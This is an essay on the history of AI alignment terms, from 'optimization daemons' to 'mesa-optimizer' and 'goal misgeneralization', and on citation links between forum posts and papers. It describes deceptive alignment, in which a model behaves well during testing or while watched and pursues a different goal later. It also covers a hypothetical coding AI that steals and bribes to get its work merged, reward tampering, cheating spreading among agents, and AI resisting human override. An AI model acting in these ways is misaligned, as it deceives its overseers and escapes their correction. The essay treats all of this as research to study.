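Researchers openly set out to replace the term "optimization daemon", and succeeded. Yudkowsky had explained it in Arbital's *Optimization daemons* as an optimizer that arises because something else has been optimizing a system very hard. In his standard example, humans are daemons of natural selection. Natural selection favoured DNA that built organisms good at copying the DNA, and in one case this produced brains that make plans of their own. At first the things those brains wanted, such as food and mates, went along with having descendants. Then people began to share ideas and quickly became far more capable, and their goals stopped tracking reproduction reliably.

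Yudkowsky worried that something similar could happen inside a very capable AI. If the AI heavily optimized one of its internal parts, that part might become a mind with a goal that used to correlate with, say, having plenty of computer memory, and this mind might take over the whole AI. People turned out more humane than natural selection, but he saw no reason to expect the same luck with an AI's daemons.

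Yudkowsky wanted at least one of four conditions to hold wherever an AI optimizes anything. The optimization could be reliably too weak to produce a daemon, which seemed true of the systems of the time. The system could be too simple to contain one, like a neural network with only three layers. The AI could understand the problem well enough to avoid building reasoning machinery outside itself. Or it could create only sub-agents that share all its goals and safety properties. For example, a low-impact AI with an off-switch would make only low-impact helpers that the same switch turns off. The last two conditions make sense only for an AI that is already intelligent and building things, not for a training algorithm.

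### Daemons in ideal agents and small circuits

In a February 2017 forum post, *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, Jessica Taylor asked whether a perfect reasoner would have daemons at all. She imagined an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets, or simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens have a reason to supply a rocket that works, but they may fill it with robots that serve their own values.

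Taylor found it odd that the agent should know less about rockets than aliens running on its own computer. In her small model of how this could happen, a rocket works only if a scrambling function turns its design into a string that starts with 100 zeros. The agent can check whether a design works but can't find a working one. The aliens know working designs and send a treacherous one, which the agent accepts because it cares more about reaching Neptune than about loyalty. If the agent could see everything the aliens know, it would pick a working design itself and ignore their advice. Taylor thought an ideal agent should be able to do this.

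Twelve days later, in *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system*, Taylor decided that the argument probably fails in some cases. She pictured an agent as a tree, with the main goal at the top and sub-agents pursuing sub-goals below. The goal can become corrupted at every level, so even a maximally efficient agent would spend some of its resources on defence. She compared this to cancer in whales. A cancer can take over a whale, but the whale then can't feed. Any other animal that lived as whales do would also need defences against cancer, so whales are at no special disadvantage.

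Her analogy is less reassuring if people want more protection than efficiency requires, because the slowdown may compound. If each of seven nested levels made the work inside it take 10% longer, the whole job would take almost twice as long. One commenter doubted that well-built minds have the problem at all. The commenter wrote that the human visual system never seems to attempt a takeover, and that it would be silly to call optical illusions daemons.

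Christiano's *Open question* (2018) moved the discussion closer to machine learning. If somebody searches for a program that has predicted well in the past and uses it to predict the future, the search may find a planner that predicts well only because it has worked out that bad predictors don't survive. Once that reason no longer holds, the planner may start using its predictions for its own ends. Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a daemon of this kind. He suspected that it couldn't, because a circuit that just predicts well would be smaller than one that first has to work out whether it should. He had no proof, partly because a daemon might be so scrambled that no efficient procedure could extract the smaller circuit from it.

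The discussion of his post produced a distinction between two kinds of daemon. An "upstream" daemon pursues something that happens to cause good performance in training, much as people's appetites caused them to have children. A "downstream" daemon has a different goal and performs well as a means to it, for example to survive. Testing a system in more varied situations should expose an upstream daemon, but a downstream daemon has a reason to pass every test until it is powerful enough that it no longer needs to.

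### The 2019 definition

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (June 2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues called the daemon framework "potentially misleading" in a footnote and wrote that they hoped "to supplant" it. They objected that the term "carries anthropomorphic connotations" because it came out of discussions about humans and evolution. They knew those discussions well. Garrabrant was one of the five authors, MIRI supported the research, and they thanked Christiano and Armstrong for feedback.

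The term "mesa-optimizer" comes from "mesa", Greek for "below", chosen as the opposite of "meta". The base optimizer is usually a training algorithm that adjusts a network's weights to improve a score, called the base objective. If the trained network is also an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer, and whatever it optimizes for is its mesa-objective. The programmers choose only the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever produced good results in training.

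Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of plans, outputs or the like for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Because this definition concerns what happens inside a system, behaviour can't settle whether the system meets it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't searching for anything, since its designer did the searching. Likewise, most networks that classify images have a purpose, because training shaped them for one, but no goal.

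A toy example shows what can go wrong when a network does have a goal. Suppose developers train an agent to navigate mazes, rewarding it for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the agent may head for either. If it heads for the doors, it is "robustly aligned". If it heads for the red objects, it is "pseudo-aligned", because its objective agreed with the base objective only on the training data.

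Hubinger and colleagues used such cases to split the alignment problem into outer alignment, which means getting the base objective to match what the programmers want, and inner alignment, which means getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective. In the maze, the programmers wanted the agent to reach doors and rewarded it for doing so, so only inner alignment failed. The paper's most worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimizer with some other objective acts as its trainers want because doing so serves that objective. The two main mechanisms survived the change of name, since deceptive alignment is close to the downstream daemon of the year before and pseudo-alignment in general covers the upstream one.

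Hubinger and colleagues also kept the comparison with evolution. They wrote that evolution can be thought of as a base optimizer and human brains as mesa-optimizers, and gave the decision not to have children as a possible example of misalignment. They offered the analogy as an illustration and warned that it would not stand up to intense scrutiny. Yudkowsky had relied on it more heavily, as evidence of what strong optimization can do.

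### Four cases under two definitions

The two definitions agree about the central case and come apart around it.

| Case | Optimization daemon (Arbital) | Mesa-optimizer (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| A planner that training happened to produce inside a network | Yes | Yes |
| Humans, produced by natural selection | Yes, the standard example | Yes in the paper's own analogy, but doubtful by its definition |
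| A sub-agent with its own goals inside a larger mind | Yes | Mostly outside the paper's scope |
| A network with learned habits and no search | Unclear, because the page never defines "optimizer" | No, however purposeful it looks |

The clearest omission from the new term was the sub-agent. Hubinger and colleagues warned in bold type that "mesa-optimizer" does not mean a subsystem or sub-agent. It means the whole trained network, considered as an algorithm. They also assumed that the base optimizer is a simple algorithm, not an intelligent agent that chooses to make helpers, although they thought some of their arguments would apply to such an agent too. Taylor's tree of sub-agents, her immune system and two of Yudkowsky's four conditions are all about such an agent, so they had no obvious place in the new framework.

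On the LessWrong wiki, the term changed before the explanation did. The old entry, *Optimization daemons*, described the danger as coming from an artificial general intelligence whose optimization might produce daemons. According to the revision history, an editor first replaced "daemons" with "mesa-optimizers" and left the rest of the sentence alone. A later version was the first to mention a base optimizer, such as the training algorithm, that may produce a learned model with undesirable properties.

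This narrowing helped because in 2016 nobody could experiment on a general intelligence with parts that worked against it, but anybody with a computer could train a network. Hubinger and colleagues could therefore ask which tasks and training methods make mesa-optimizers more likely. They wrote that the machine-learning systems of 2019 certainly did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, but that it was unknown whether future ones would.

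### Do humans pass the test?

Matthew Barnett, in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, argued that humans clearly don't meet the 2019 definition, though they are supposed to be the prime example. Most of the optimizing people do is implicit. He wrote in the comments that when a person decides something, the brain usually considers at most three or four options, which habits and rules of thumb have already brought to mind. He also doubted that the brain compares the options against any explicit objective.

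Barnett's other example was a small simulated world of keys and chests. A simple network could go straight to every key by following a fixed rule of moving towards any key it sees and otherwise moving along the wall. It would look as though it were searching for ways to maximize keys, but it would contain no search and no stored objective. It would still do the wrong thing in a world where keys are useless. Barnett proposed talking about "malign generalization" instead, a phrase that another forum writer, Hjalmar Wijk, had already used.

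Hubinger replied that this was one of the major open questions about inner alignment. He thought, though he was uncertain, that all the models he was most worried about would do some sort of internal search, at least as much as humans do. He also gave a practical reason to hope so. If a dangerous model contains a search process and an objective, researchers may be able to separate the two, either by how they build the model or by examining it afterwards, and then check the objective. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he called optimization notoriously difficult to define and acknowledged that the paper defined it "in a very mechanistic way". He mentioned an alternative, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which, roughly, something has a goal if assuming so is a good way to predict what it does.

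Another co-author of the paper conceded more in the comments on Barnett's post, *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow*. He thought the word "mesa-optimizer" combined two claims. The first, which he was happy to drop, is that advanced AI systems are optimizers. The second, which he considered the important one, is that a system's own goals generally differ from the reward it was trained on, whatever the right account of goals turns out to be. He thought it a shame that the paper had entangled the two. He still wanted to talk about goals, because the term "malign generalization" leaves them out and so doesn't explain enough about where the danger comes from.

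Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher in the same thread, distinguished three worries. The broadest is that a system behaves badly in new situations for any reason. The next is that it competently pursues the wrong goal, with or without an explicit search. The narrowest is that it contains an explicit search with the wrong objective. Shah worried most about the second and complained that readers of the 2019 paper came away worrying about the third.

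Someone else defended the 2019 term "mesa-optimizer" with a story about a prison. Alice thinks about escaping all day. Carol never plans to escape, though she would walk out through an open door. Bob reads, exercises and complains about the weather like Carol, but works on an escape plan for one hour a day. The prison has five layers of security, each 90% reliable. Carol has a 99.999% chance of staying inside, because all five layers would have to fail by chance. Bob, like Alice, will eventually arrange for all five to fail at once. On this view, explicit planning explains only a small part of human behaviour, but that part is enough to be dangerous.

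Shah agreed that Bob is dangerous but said the definition still affects what researchers do about him. If they expect a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense, they may look for its objective in the network's weights and check that it is the right one. Shah didn't think this would work for Bob, who has no single objective to find.

*Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), a popular account on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the best reason to keep the narrow sense of "mesa-optimizer". Suppose developers train a robot to put strawberries in a metal bucket, but it learns to throw them at the brightest thing around. They then test it at night beside a streetlight. If the robot acts on reflex, it throws strawberries at the streetlight, and the developers notice and retrain it. If it can plan and understands its situation, it puts them in the bucket until nobody is watching. Ordinary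 testing catches only the first robot, though both have learned the same wrong goal, and a term that ignores how a system works inside can't distinguish them.

The same post shows how loosely people use the word. Its author calls himself a mesa-optimizer relative to evolution, and calls teachers who teach to the test mesa-optimizers for the Department of Education, although nobody produced the teachers by searching for algorithms. LessWrong's current wiki entry still gives humans as the example. In ordinary use, "mesa-optimizer" has kept much of the breadth of "daemon", although its formal definition is narrow.

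Hubinger has since defended the vocabulary for the case it was designed for, but granted that it doesn't suit every way of training a model. For example, a developer who trains a language model to predict text doesn't usually want a system that cares only about predicting text, which is what inner alignment in the 2019 sense would produce.

### Goal misgeneralization

Machine-learning researchers settled on "goal misgeneralization" as the term for Shah's middle level, in which an agent in a situation unlike its training keeps its skills but pursues something other than the reward it was trained on. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first called this "objective robustness failure", a phrase Hubinger had used on the Alignment Forum. By the time they published at a conference in 2022, they had adopted Shah's term, partly to avoid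 having two terms for one phenomenon. They avoided "mesa-optimization" because they didn't want to depend on any notion of optimization, and they wrote that their work did not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

The main experiment in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

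Another experiment closely resembles the 2019 example of the red doors. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour and not the shape. Neither agent needs an internal search to behave this way, because a habit of moving towards a certain colour would be enough. The paper that defined mesa-optimizers by their internal workings thus illustrated pseudo-alignment with a failure that fits the behavioural term equally well.

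Langosco and colleagues also used Barnett's world of keys and chests. They trained an agent where chests were plentiful and keys scarce, then tested it where keys were plentiful and chests scarce. The agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys shown in its on-screen inventory.

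To separate a misdirected agent from an incompetent one, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path, that it is heading for some goal or that it is a mechanism without one. In a small grid, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that an agent was goal-directed when it walked reliably to where the goal used to be. The probability was 0.07 for an agent that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. They acknowledged that this calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger worlds, but it gave the term an exact meaning without any reference to the inside of the network.

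Researchers looked inside the CoinRun agent, and their findings complicate attempts to identify its objective that way. The training method uses two networks: an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates at the wall where the level ends, whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made the wall passable. If the actor had shared the critic's objective, it would have stayed at the wall, but it kept moving right all 114 times it got there. Examining only the critic would have led to the wrong prediction of the agent's behaviour.

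Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. They said that a model has a goal in some setting if its behaviour there amounts to doing a certain task well, and explicitly did not require it to represent or desire anything. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, they also required that the model be able to pursue the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little extra training or a better prompt would get it to do so. Otherwise they treated the failure as a lack of skill.

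One of Shah and colleagues' examples used an agent that other researchers had trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot sometimes showed it the way. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and kept losing points, even though it could see its own score. When they turned the agent's view of the world upside down, it got stuck. They counted only the first failure as goal misgeneralization. That failure was also worse for the agent's score, since an agent that stood still would have lost no points.

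In another example, a language model's prompt contained ten sample conversations in which it asked the user for the values of two unknowns and then worked out a sum. When asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it replied "What's 6?" It had apparently picked up the goal of asking at least one question first. No one would have called this a daemon, and the 2019 definition gives no reason to call it a mesa-optimizer. The broader term "goal misgeneralization" makes the phenomenon easy to study, but it also covers many cases that have little to do with the original worry.

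Shah and colleagues tried to preserve the original worry by describing a hypothetical AI that writes software and has learned the goal of getting people to click "merge" on its work. For a long time, writing useful code is the best way to achieve this, but later the AI finds that it can steal billions of dollars and bribe people to click. They also conceded that they had designed many of their real examples to produce the failure, so these didn't show how common it is in practice.

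The new term clearly distinguished such failures from reward hacking. The boat in CoastRunners earned a high reward, and a better reward function would have helped. The CoinRun agent earned a low reward in the new levels even though its reward function was already correct, so it needed more varied training levels instead.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) took a position between the behavioural and mechanistic definitions by focusing on goals that a network represents internally, whether or not it plans explicitly. It gives a good argument for caring about what is inside the network. Suppose a network plans with one component that predicts the results of its actions and another that judges those results. Better predictions usually make the network behave better in new situations, but if the judging component is biased, they may only help it pursue the wrong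 goal more competently.

### Transformers that optimize as they read

In 2023, "mesa-optimization" gained a meaning that had almost nothing to do with safety. Large language models can learn a new task from examples in their input without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. To explain it, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learns to run a small learning algorithm on whatever it is reading. They took the term from Hubinger and colleagues to stress that the algorithm comes from training and that nobody built it in.

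A simple case shows what this means. Suppose the input is 1, 2, 4 and the network has to predict the next number. It could assume that each number is the previous one multiplied by some unknown factor Φ and choose Φ to minimize the squared error on the numbers so far:

L(Φ) = ½(2 − Φ × 1)² + ½(4 − Φ × 2)²

Gradient descent, the standard training method, starts from a guess and moves it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. From Φ = 0, the direction is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10. With a step size of 0.2, Φ becomes 2, and the prediction after 4 is 8. Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a single simplified transformer layer can carry out such a step in one pass. Φ exists only in the network's temporary activity and is lost when the input is removed.

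They then trained networks on artificial sequences and found that single simplified layers had learned to do this almost exactly. A deeper simplified network was harder to interpret, but they could reproduce its behaviour using 16 numbers instead of 3,200 for each attention head (one of the parallel units in each layer). In full seven-layer transformers, the prediction error fell as the input got longer, almost exactly as it would after seven steps of their proposed algorithm. These results are good evidence for the explanation in small networks trained on artificial data, the only settings they tested.

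A trained network that searches through possible values of Φ arguably satisfies the 2019 definition, since Hubinger and colleagues counted learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible parameters. But its objective is only to fit the numbers in the input, which is very different from an AI whose objective is to get more memory.

Still, one finding looks like a mild case of pseudo-alignment, though von Oswald and colleagues didn't present it as one. After training the transformers on sequences, they gave them a different task, in which each input was followed by its answer (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂). The networks kept using each number to predict the next, so they learned from the relevant pairs, such as x₁ and y₁, but also from meaningless ones, such as y₁ and x₂. The internal objective had been right for the training data but was partly wrong for the new task, which made the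 networks' predictions worse than they could have been.

Later work made the claim more precise and then moved away from it. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer will learn to take one step of gradient descent under a certain condition on the data, and that it generally won't without that condition. Meanwhile, von Oswald's group had designed a "mesa-layer" that finds the best Φ in a single step. In *MesaNet* (2025), von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues used an improved version of the layer to build language models with up to a billion parameters. These models predicted text better than several rival designs of the same size, although ordinary transformers were still better at recalling details from their input.

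The optimizer in MesaNet isn't a mesa-optimizer by the 2019 definition, because engineers built it in. Hubinger and colleagues had discussed this kind of case, using the example of TreeQN, a program that plans by searching a tree of possible futures. They called it an optimizer by design. Von Oswald and colleagues adopted the term in 2023 for an algorithm that arose during training. Two years later, they used "mesa" in the name of a component they had designed themselves.

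*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open safety problems, is one of the few works to connect the two meanings of mesa-optimization. One section asks whether in-context learning is due to mesa-optimization. The survey finds overwhelming evidence that transformers can solve simple learning tasks this way, but very little research on harder ones. It identifies the objectives a transformer can optimize for internally as a key unknown. This is the 2019 question about mesa-objectives, which experiments on number sequences don't answer.

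### What researchers write in 2025 and 2026

"Goal misgeneralization" is now the usual term in reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows what researchers gained by defining it mathematically. Suppose an agent earns 1 for getting a coin, which is at the end of the level in 98 out of 100 training levels. An agent that always runs to the end averages 0.98, so training that aims for a high average and stops within 0.05 of the best possible score may produce this agent. The paper instead proposes minimizing the largest regret, which is the biggest gap on any level between the best possible score and the agent's. Running to the end leaves a gap of 1 on two levels, so this method rejects it. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible under the first approach but not the second. In its experiments with small grid worlds, regret-based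 methods were more robust, although they didn't always find the ideal policy.

Researchers writing about advanced AI often pair "goal misgeneralization" with "goal misspecification". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) equates misspecification with a failure of outer alignment, a concept it credits to the 2019 paper, and uses CoinRun to explain misgeneralization. It also classes reward tampering as a kind of goal misgeneralization, whereas Skalse and colleagues had classed it as a special case of reward hacking. The two classifications reflect a disagreement about what goes wrong. A system that seizes control of its reward may have exploited a flaw in the specification, or it may have learned to pursue the reward itself instead of what its designers intended.

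Mesa-optimization has become the name for a danger that is more hidden than goal misgeneralization. *The Veto Variable*, a September 2026 paper about AI systems that have reasons to resist human override, describes the two as separate routes to a bad goal and adds that mesa-optimization may conceal itself. Shah and colleagues had called mesa-optimization a type of goal misgeneralization, while Langosco and colleagues had called them distinct behaviours that can occur together. This last description fits the 2019 definition of mesa-optimization best. A mesa-optimizer may have the right objective, in which case nothing has misgeneralized, and the CoinRun agent may have misgeneralized without being a mesa-optimizer. An agent that searches for routes to red objects in a maze with blue doors is an example of both.

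## Did the new names cut the link to earlier reasoning?

If the new names cut researchers off from the forums, papers that replaced an old term should cite only other papers, while papers that kept the old term should still cite the forum texts. Ten papers published between 2016 and 2026 allow a rough test, though they are not a random sample.

Six of them introduced, redefined or reused one of the renamed terms. The other four use Goodhart's law for other purposes. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) is about aligning a general AI when some basic questions have no certain answer. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which Garrabrant co-wrote, is about agents that are part of the world they act on. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) collects real cases of harm caused by overemphasizing metrics, and *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) examines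 which models could be informative about AI causing human extinction.

In the table, a step is one citation. A paper that cites a forum text for the idea is one step away from that text, and a paper that cites the first paper instead is two steps away.

| Paper | Idea | What it cites for the idea | Steps to a forum text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Low impact | Armstrong's 2012 post | 1 |
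| The same paper | Wireheading | Five academic papers | 2 or more |
| Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018 | Goodhart's four variants | Garrabrant's post | 1 |
| *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, 2018 | The regressional variant | Manheim and Garrabrant | 2 |
| Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | Optimization daemons | Yudkowsky's Arbital page | 1 |
| *Embedded Agency*, 2019 | The four variants | Manheim and Garrabrant | 2 |
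| *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI*, 2020 | The four variants | Manheim and Garrabrant | 2 |
| Von Oswald and colleagues, 2023 | Mesa-optimization | Hubinger and colleagues | 2 |
| *Extinction Risks from AI*, 2024 | Goodhart's law in AI | Manheim and Garrabrant, among others | 2 |
| *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, 2025 | Wireheading | Bostrom's book for the definition; Yudkowsky's 2001 text in a longer list | 1 |
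| Vaid, 2026 | Reward hacking | The 2016 paper; Skalse and colleagues | 3 or more by way of the 2016 paper |

A new name did not always cut the link to earlier forum writing. Amodei and colleagues renamed "low impact" but cited a forum post for the idea. They kept the word "wireheading" for its narrower sense, and there they cited five papers from 2011 to 2016, including Ring and Orseau's, and nothing from the forums.

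The 2016 paper's reference list gives the author, title and year of Armstrong's post, but not its web address or the fact that it appeared on LessWrong. The list does give web addresses for a recording of a Super Mario glitch and for blogs by Christiano, Steinhardt and Olah, who all co-wrote the paper. Readers can still find Armstrong's post by searching for its title.

Hubinger and colleagues kept the link by renaming the idea openly. They explained why they wanted to replace the term "optimization daemons", and their footnote cites the Arbital page. Eight of the 35 works in their reference list are forum posts, blog posts or wiki pages. Manheim and Garrabrant list only seven works, and two of them are LessWrong posts. One is Garrabrant's, listed with its date and web address, and the other is Gregory Lewis's 2014 post "Why the tails come apart", which they credit as the source of another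 name for the regressional variant.

Each generation of papers adds a step between the reader and the original forum text. The first paper to use a forum idea tends to cite the forum text, and later papers cite that first paper. Even *Embedded Agency*, one of whose authors wrote the original post, refers readers to the 2018 paper for the four mechanisms. This is normal, since scientists usually cite the most complete and formal version of an idea. But a reader who stops at the 2018 paper misses the remedies and the treacherous turn, which only the post discusses.

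The paper by Africa and Ting is an exception, because it cites a forum text directly more than two decades later, though its citations aren't very clear. It credits its definition of wireheading to "Nick 2014", which is Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with the author's first name and surname reversed. Yudkowsky's 2001 text comes last in a list of seven works that discuss wireheading theoretically. Another work on that list, Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives", first appeared in 2008 but is dated 2018, the year of a reprint, so a reader who relied on the dates would get the history wrong.

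### What larger studies have counted

Ten papers are too few to show how common any of this is. The larger studies described here measure related things, but none counts how often papers cite forum posts. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), by Kirchner and colleagues, compares 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum with 707 preprints (papers posted online before or instead of journal publication). In that sample, theoretical work was mostly on the forum and applied work mostly in the preprints. This suggests another reason why someone who reads only papers would miss the older arguments. Most of them are theory, and much of the theory stayed on the forum whatever people called it.

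Reviews of the field often leave out the forums. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) covers only peer-reviewed research and acknowledges that this excludes LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which it describes as central platforms for some communities. It also excludes preprints. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Manheim and Garrabrant's paper and *Risks from Learned Optimization* all came out as preprints, so the rule would exclude both the forum texts and the papers that brought their ideas into academic writing.

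The new vocabulary can also affect which papers a survey finds. *AI safety* (2020) counts publications in the academic databases Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar. Its eleven search areas include reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift, three of the five problems in the 2016 paper. None of the areas is named after wireheading or low impact. Unless the search for reward hacking also included "wireheading", it would have missed earlier work on the same problem under that name.

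Reference lists are imperfect evidence. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) studies the separation between AI safety and AI ethics researchers by measuring who writes papers with whom. It rejects citations as too noisy and a poor sign of how people received an idea. The same caution applies to the reference lists of the ten papers.

### Wei Dai's message of 2003

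The best evidence against blaming the new names is a case where the link broke before any paper was involved. On 31 December 2003, Wei Dai posted a short message to the SL4 mailing list with the subject line "'friendly' humans?", a play on "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for an AI that stays benevolent. Dai asked why people are not faithful servants of their genes. Genes had built human brains in the hope, as he put it, that the brains would stay friendly to them. Yet whole societies were having too few children to replace themselves, despite unprecedented wealth.

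Dai's explanation relied on memes, in the older sense of ideas that spread from one mind to another. He thought genes had two ways of keeping people friendly to them. One was built-in desires, which were easy to get around once people had technology such as birth control. The other was a set of beliefs that children learn and that justify serving one's genes. In his view, the best such defence that evolution had produced in hundreds of thousands of years was belief in a God who wants people to be fertile. Dai argued that since the invention of the printing press, parasitic memes had been evolving too fast for the genes and their allied beliefs to keep up.

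Dai thought this was a bad sign for AI, because a superintelligence would easily get around any desires or constraints people built into it and might find their arguments for being friendly to humans as silly as "fill the earth" theism. But he also saw hope, since an AI, unlike a person, doesn't need memes to function. People could limit themselves to one superintelligence, or stop several from communicating, especially about philosophy. If an AI consisted of many internal agents, its designers could try to make the channels between them unsuitable for passing on memes.

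Dai later reposted the message as *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*, writing that few people had noticed it and that he had largely forgotten it himself. He thinks MIRI probably reinvented the idea around 2016. He remembers hearing people talk about inner and outer alignment at a MIRI workshop on decision theory and thinking the idea was new. He rediscovered his own message through a mention in LessWrong's wiki entry on mesa-optimization, though he may also have heard about it on a podcast.

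The link broke inside the forums, years before Hubinger and colleagues replaced the word "daemon". Renaming didn't cause the break, because Dai had never named his idea. A name might even have helped later writers search for it.

Dai was right to say "probably". Yudkowsky was active on SL4 and may well have read the message in 2003, but he could also have reached the idea another way. Richard Dawkins had written in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that people can rebel against their genes, and many forum writers knew the book.

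Only part of Dai's argument reappeared in 2016. Like Dai, Arbital and Hubinger et al. compare people with what evolution selected them for, but they explain the mismatch differently. In their accounts, selection gave people goals that merely used to go along with having descendants, whereas in Dai's, people are won over by ideas from outside. He notes that this part of his argument has received much less discussion.

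Dai thinks the message has aged well except for its hopeful last paragraph. He doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that language models absorb people's memes from the start by learning from human writing, and developers now run them in groups whose members read each other's work. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread among agents through a shared record, the kind of channel Dai had wanted designers to make unsuitable.

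Most replies to the repost are about birth rates. One commenter pointed out that crowded rats and mice also have fewer surviving young, and rodents don't have memes. If crowding also explains low human birth rates, human brains are doing a poor job of passing on genes because their surroundings are unlike those they evolved in. That would make people an example of goal misgeneralization and weaken Dai's theory. Another commenter doubted that crowding was the cause, because hunter-gatherers whose extended families shared one room had less privacy than most people in Tokyo do.

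Dai's 2003 message also left out a probable source. He now thinks he was probably influenced by a section on "philosophical crisis" in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, published only two years earlier. In such a crisis, an AI discovers a fact that frees it from its programmers, such as a deliberate lie they told it.

### Absorbed, overwritten or forgotten

In the 1968 edition of *Social Theory and Social Structure*, the sociologist Robert Merton described another way for sources to disappear, which he called "obliteration by incorporation". An idea can become so widely accepted in a field that writers stop citing its originator, and eventually few readers know who that was. For example, biologists don't usually cite Watson and Crick when they write that DNA is a double helix, and the missing citation is a sign of the idea's success.

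If obliteration by incorporation explained the missing forum citations, researchers would know the substance of the old arguments and omit only their source. The popular wording of Goodhart's law fits this description. Amodei and colleagues cite Goodhart and then put a version of the popular sentence in quotation marks, as though he had written it. *Extinction Risks from AI* presents the popular wording as the law itself and says that it comes from economics. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* is unusually careful among the ten papers, quoting Goodhart's own sentence and crediting Strathern with the popular one.

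The comparison between AI training and evolution partly lost its link to earlier reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues explain the comparison over several paragraphs without crediting anyone, except in a footnote about where the word "daemon" came from.

The arguments about low impact don't fit the pattern in which a field absorbs an idea and forgets its source. Researchers who work on side effects have not absorbed Armstrong's point about the joint impact of several AIs. If they had, newcomers would learn it even if nobody remembered who made it. The new terms are probably also too recent for researchers to have stopped citing their sources, since papers from late 2026 still cite the 2016 paper for reward hacking.

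Merton had another term, "palimpsestic syndrome", that describes the reference lists better. It means crediting an idea to the recent author in whose work one found it, which hides the earlier source. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* credits Manheim and Garrabrant with developing the taxonomy of four failure modes, though they write in their own paper that Garrabrant had already introduced the four categories. Little credit is lost here, because Garrabrant is named either way. Renaming can't have caused the misattribution, because the four variants kept their names.

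Hardly anyone had read Dai's message, so it was neither absorbed nor overwritten. Merton's work on independent discovery is more relevant to this case. He argued that scientists very often make the same discovery separately, and that this is normal. On this view, it isn't surprising that people who thought hard about evolution and AI made the same comparison twice.

### What keeps the link

Wiki pages can connect names that papers don't. LessWrong's entry on mesa-optimization once opened by saying that earlier work had used the names "inner optimizer" and "optimization daemons", and it cited Dai's message and the Arbital page. An editor later replaced the opening sentence with one that calls the 2019 paper the primary reference. Both citations remained elsewhere in the entry, and Dai found his message through it. The connection depended on volunteers, any of whom could have removed it while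 tidying the page.

The forum texts also need to be maintained. Work on Arbital stopped in 2017, and the site gradually became slow and unreliable. In early 2025, LessWrong's team worked with MIRI to move Arbital's public pages to LessWrong. Hubinger and colleagues' reference still gives the old address. Manheim and Garrabrant's reference to Garrabrant's post gives a temporary address that LessWrong used while testing its new site. Both references work only as long as somebody redirects visitors. Copies also help preserve the texts, and the collection that Kirchner and colleagues assembled in 2022 includes 223 Arbital pages.

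People who write for both forum and academic readers also keep the link to the earlier reasoning, at least for a while. Manheim pushed to turn Garrabrant's post into a paper because he thought a paper would reach more people. He, Garrabrant and others spent about a hundred more hours on it, and the paper received over 50 citations in roughly four years. But authors forget, and Dai did not recognize an idea close to his own when he heard it at the workshop.

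Turning posts into papers isn't always possible. The moderators of the main preprint server rejected Neel Nanda's widely read analysis of how a small network learns arithmetic, then rejected it again after he reformatted it to look like a paper. Many people search only academic databases, so they miss work like this. One research consultant, who used to summarize evidence for governments and companies, recalled almost always excluding anything these databases didn't list. That consultant would have been just as likely to miss a post called "reward hacking" as one called "wireheading".

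### What newcomers gained and missed

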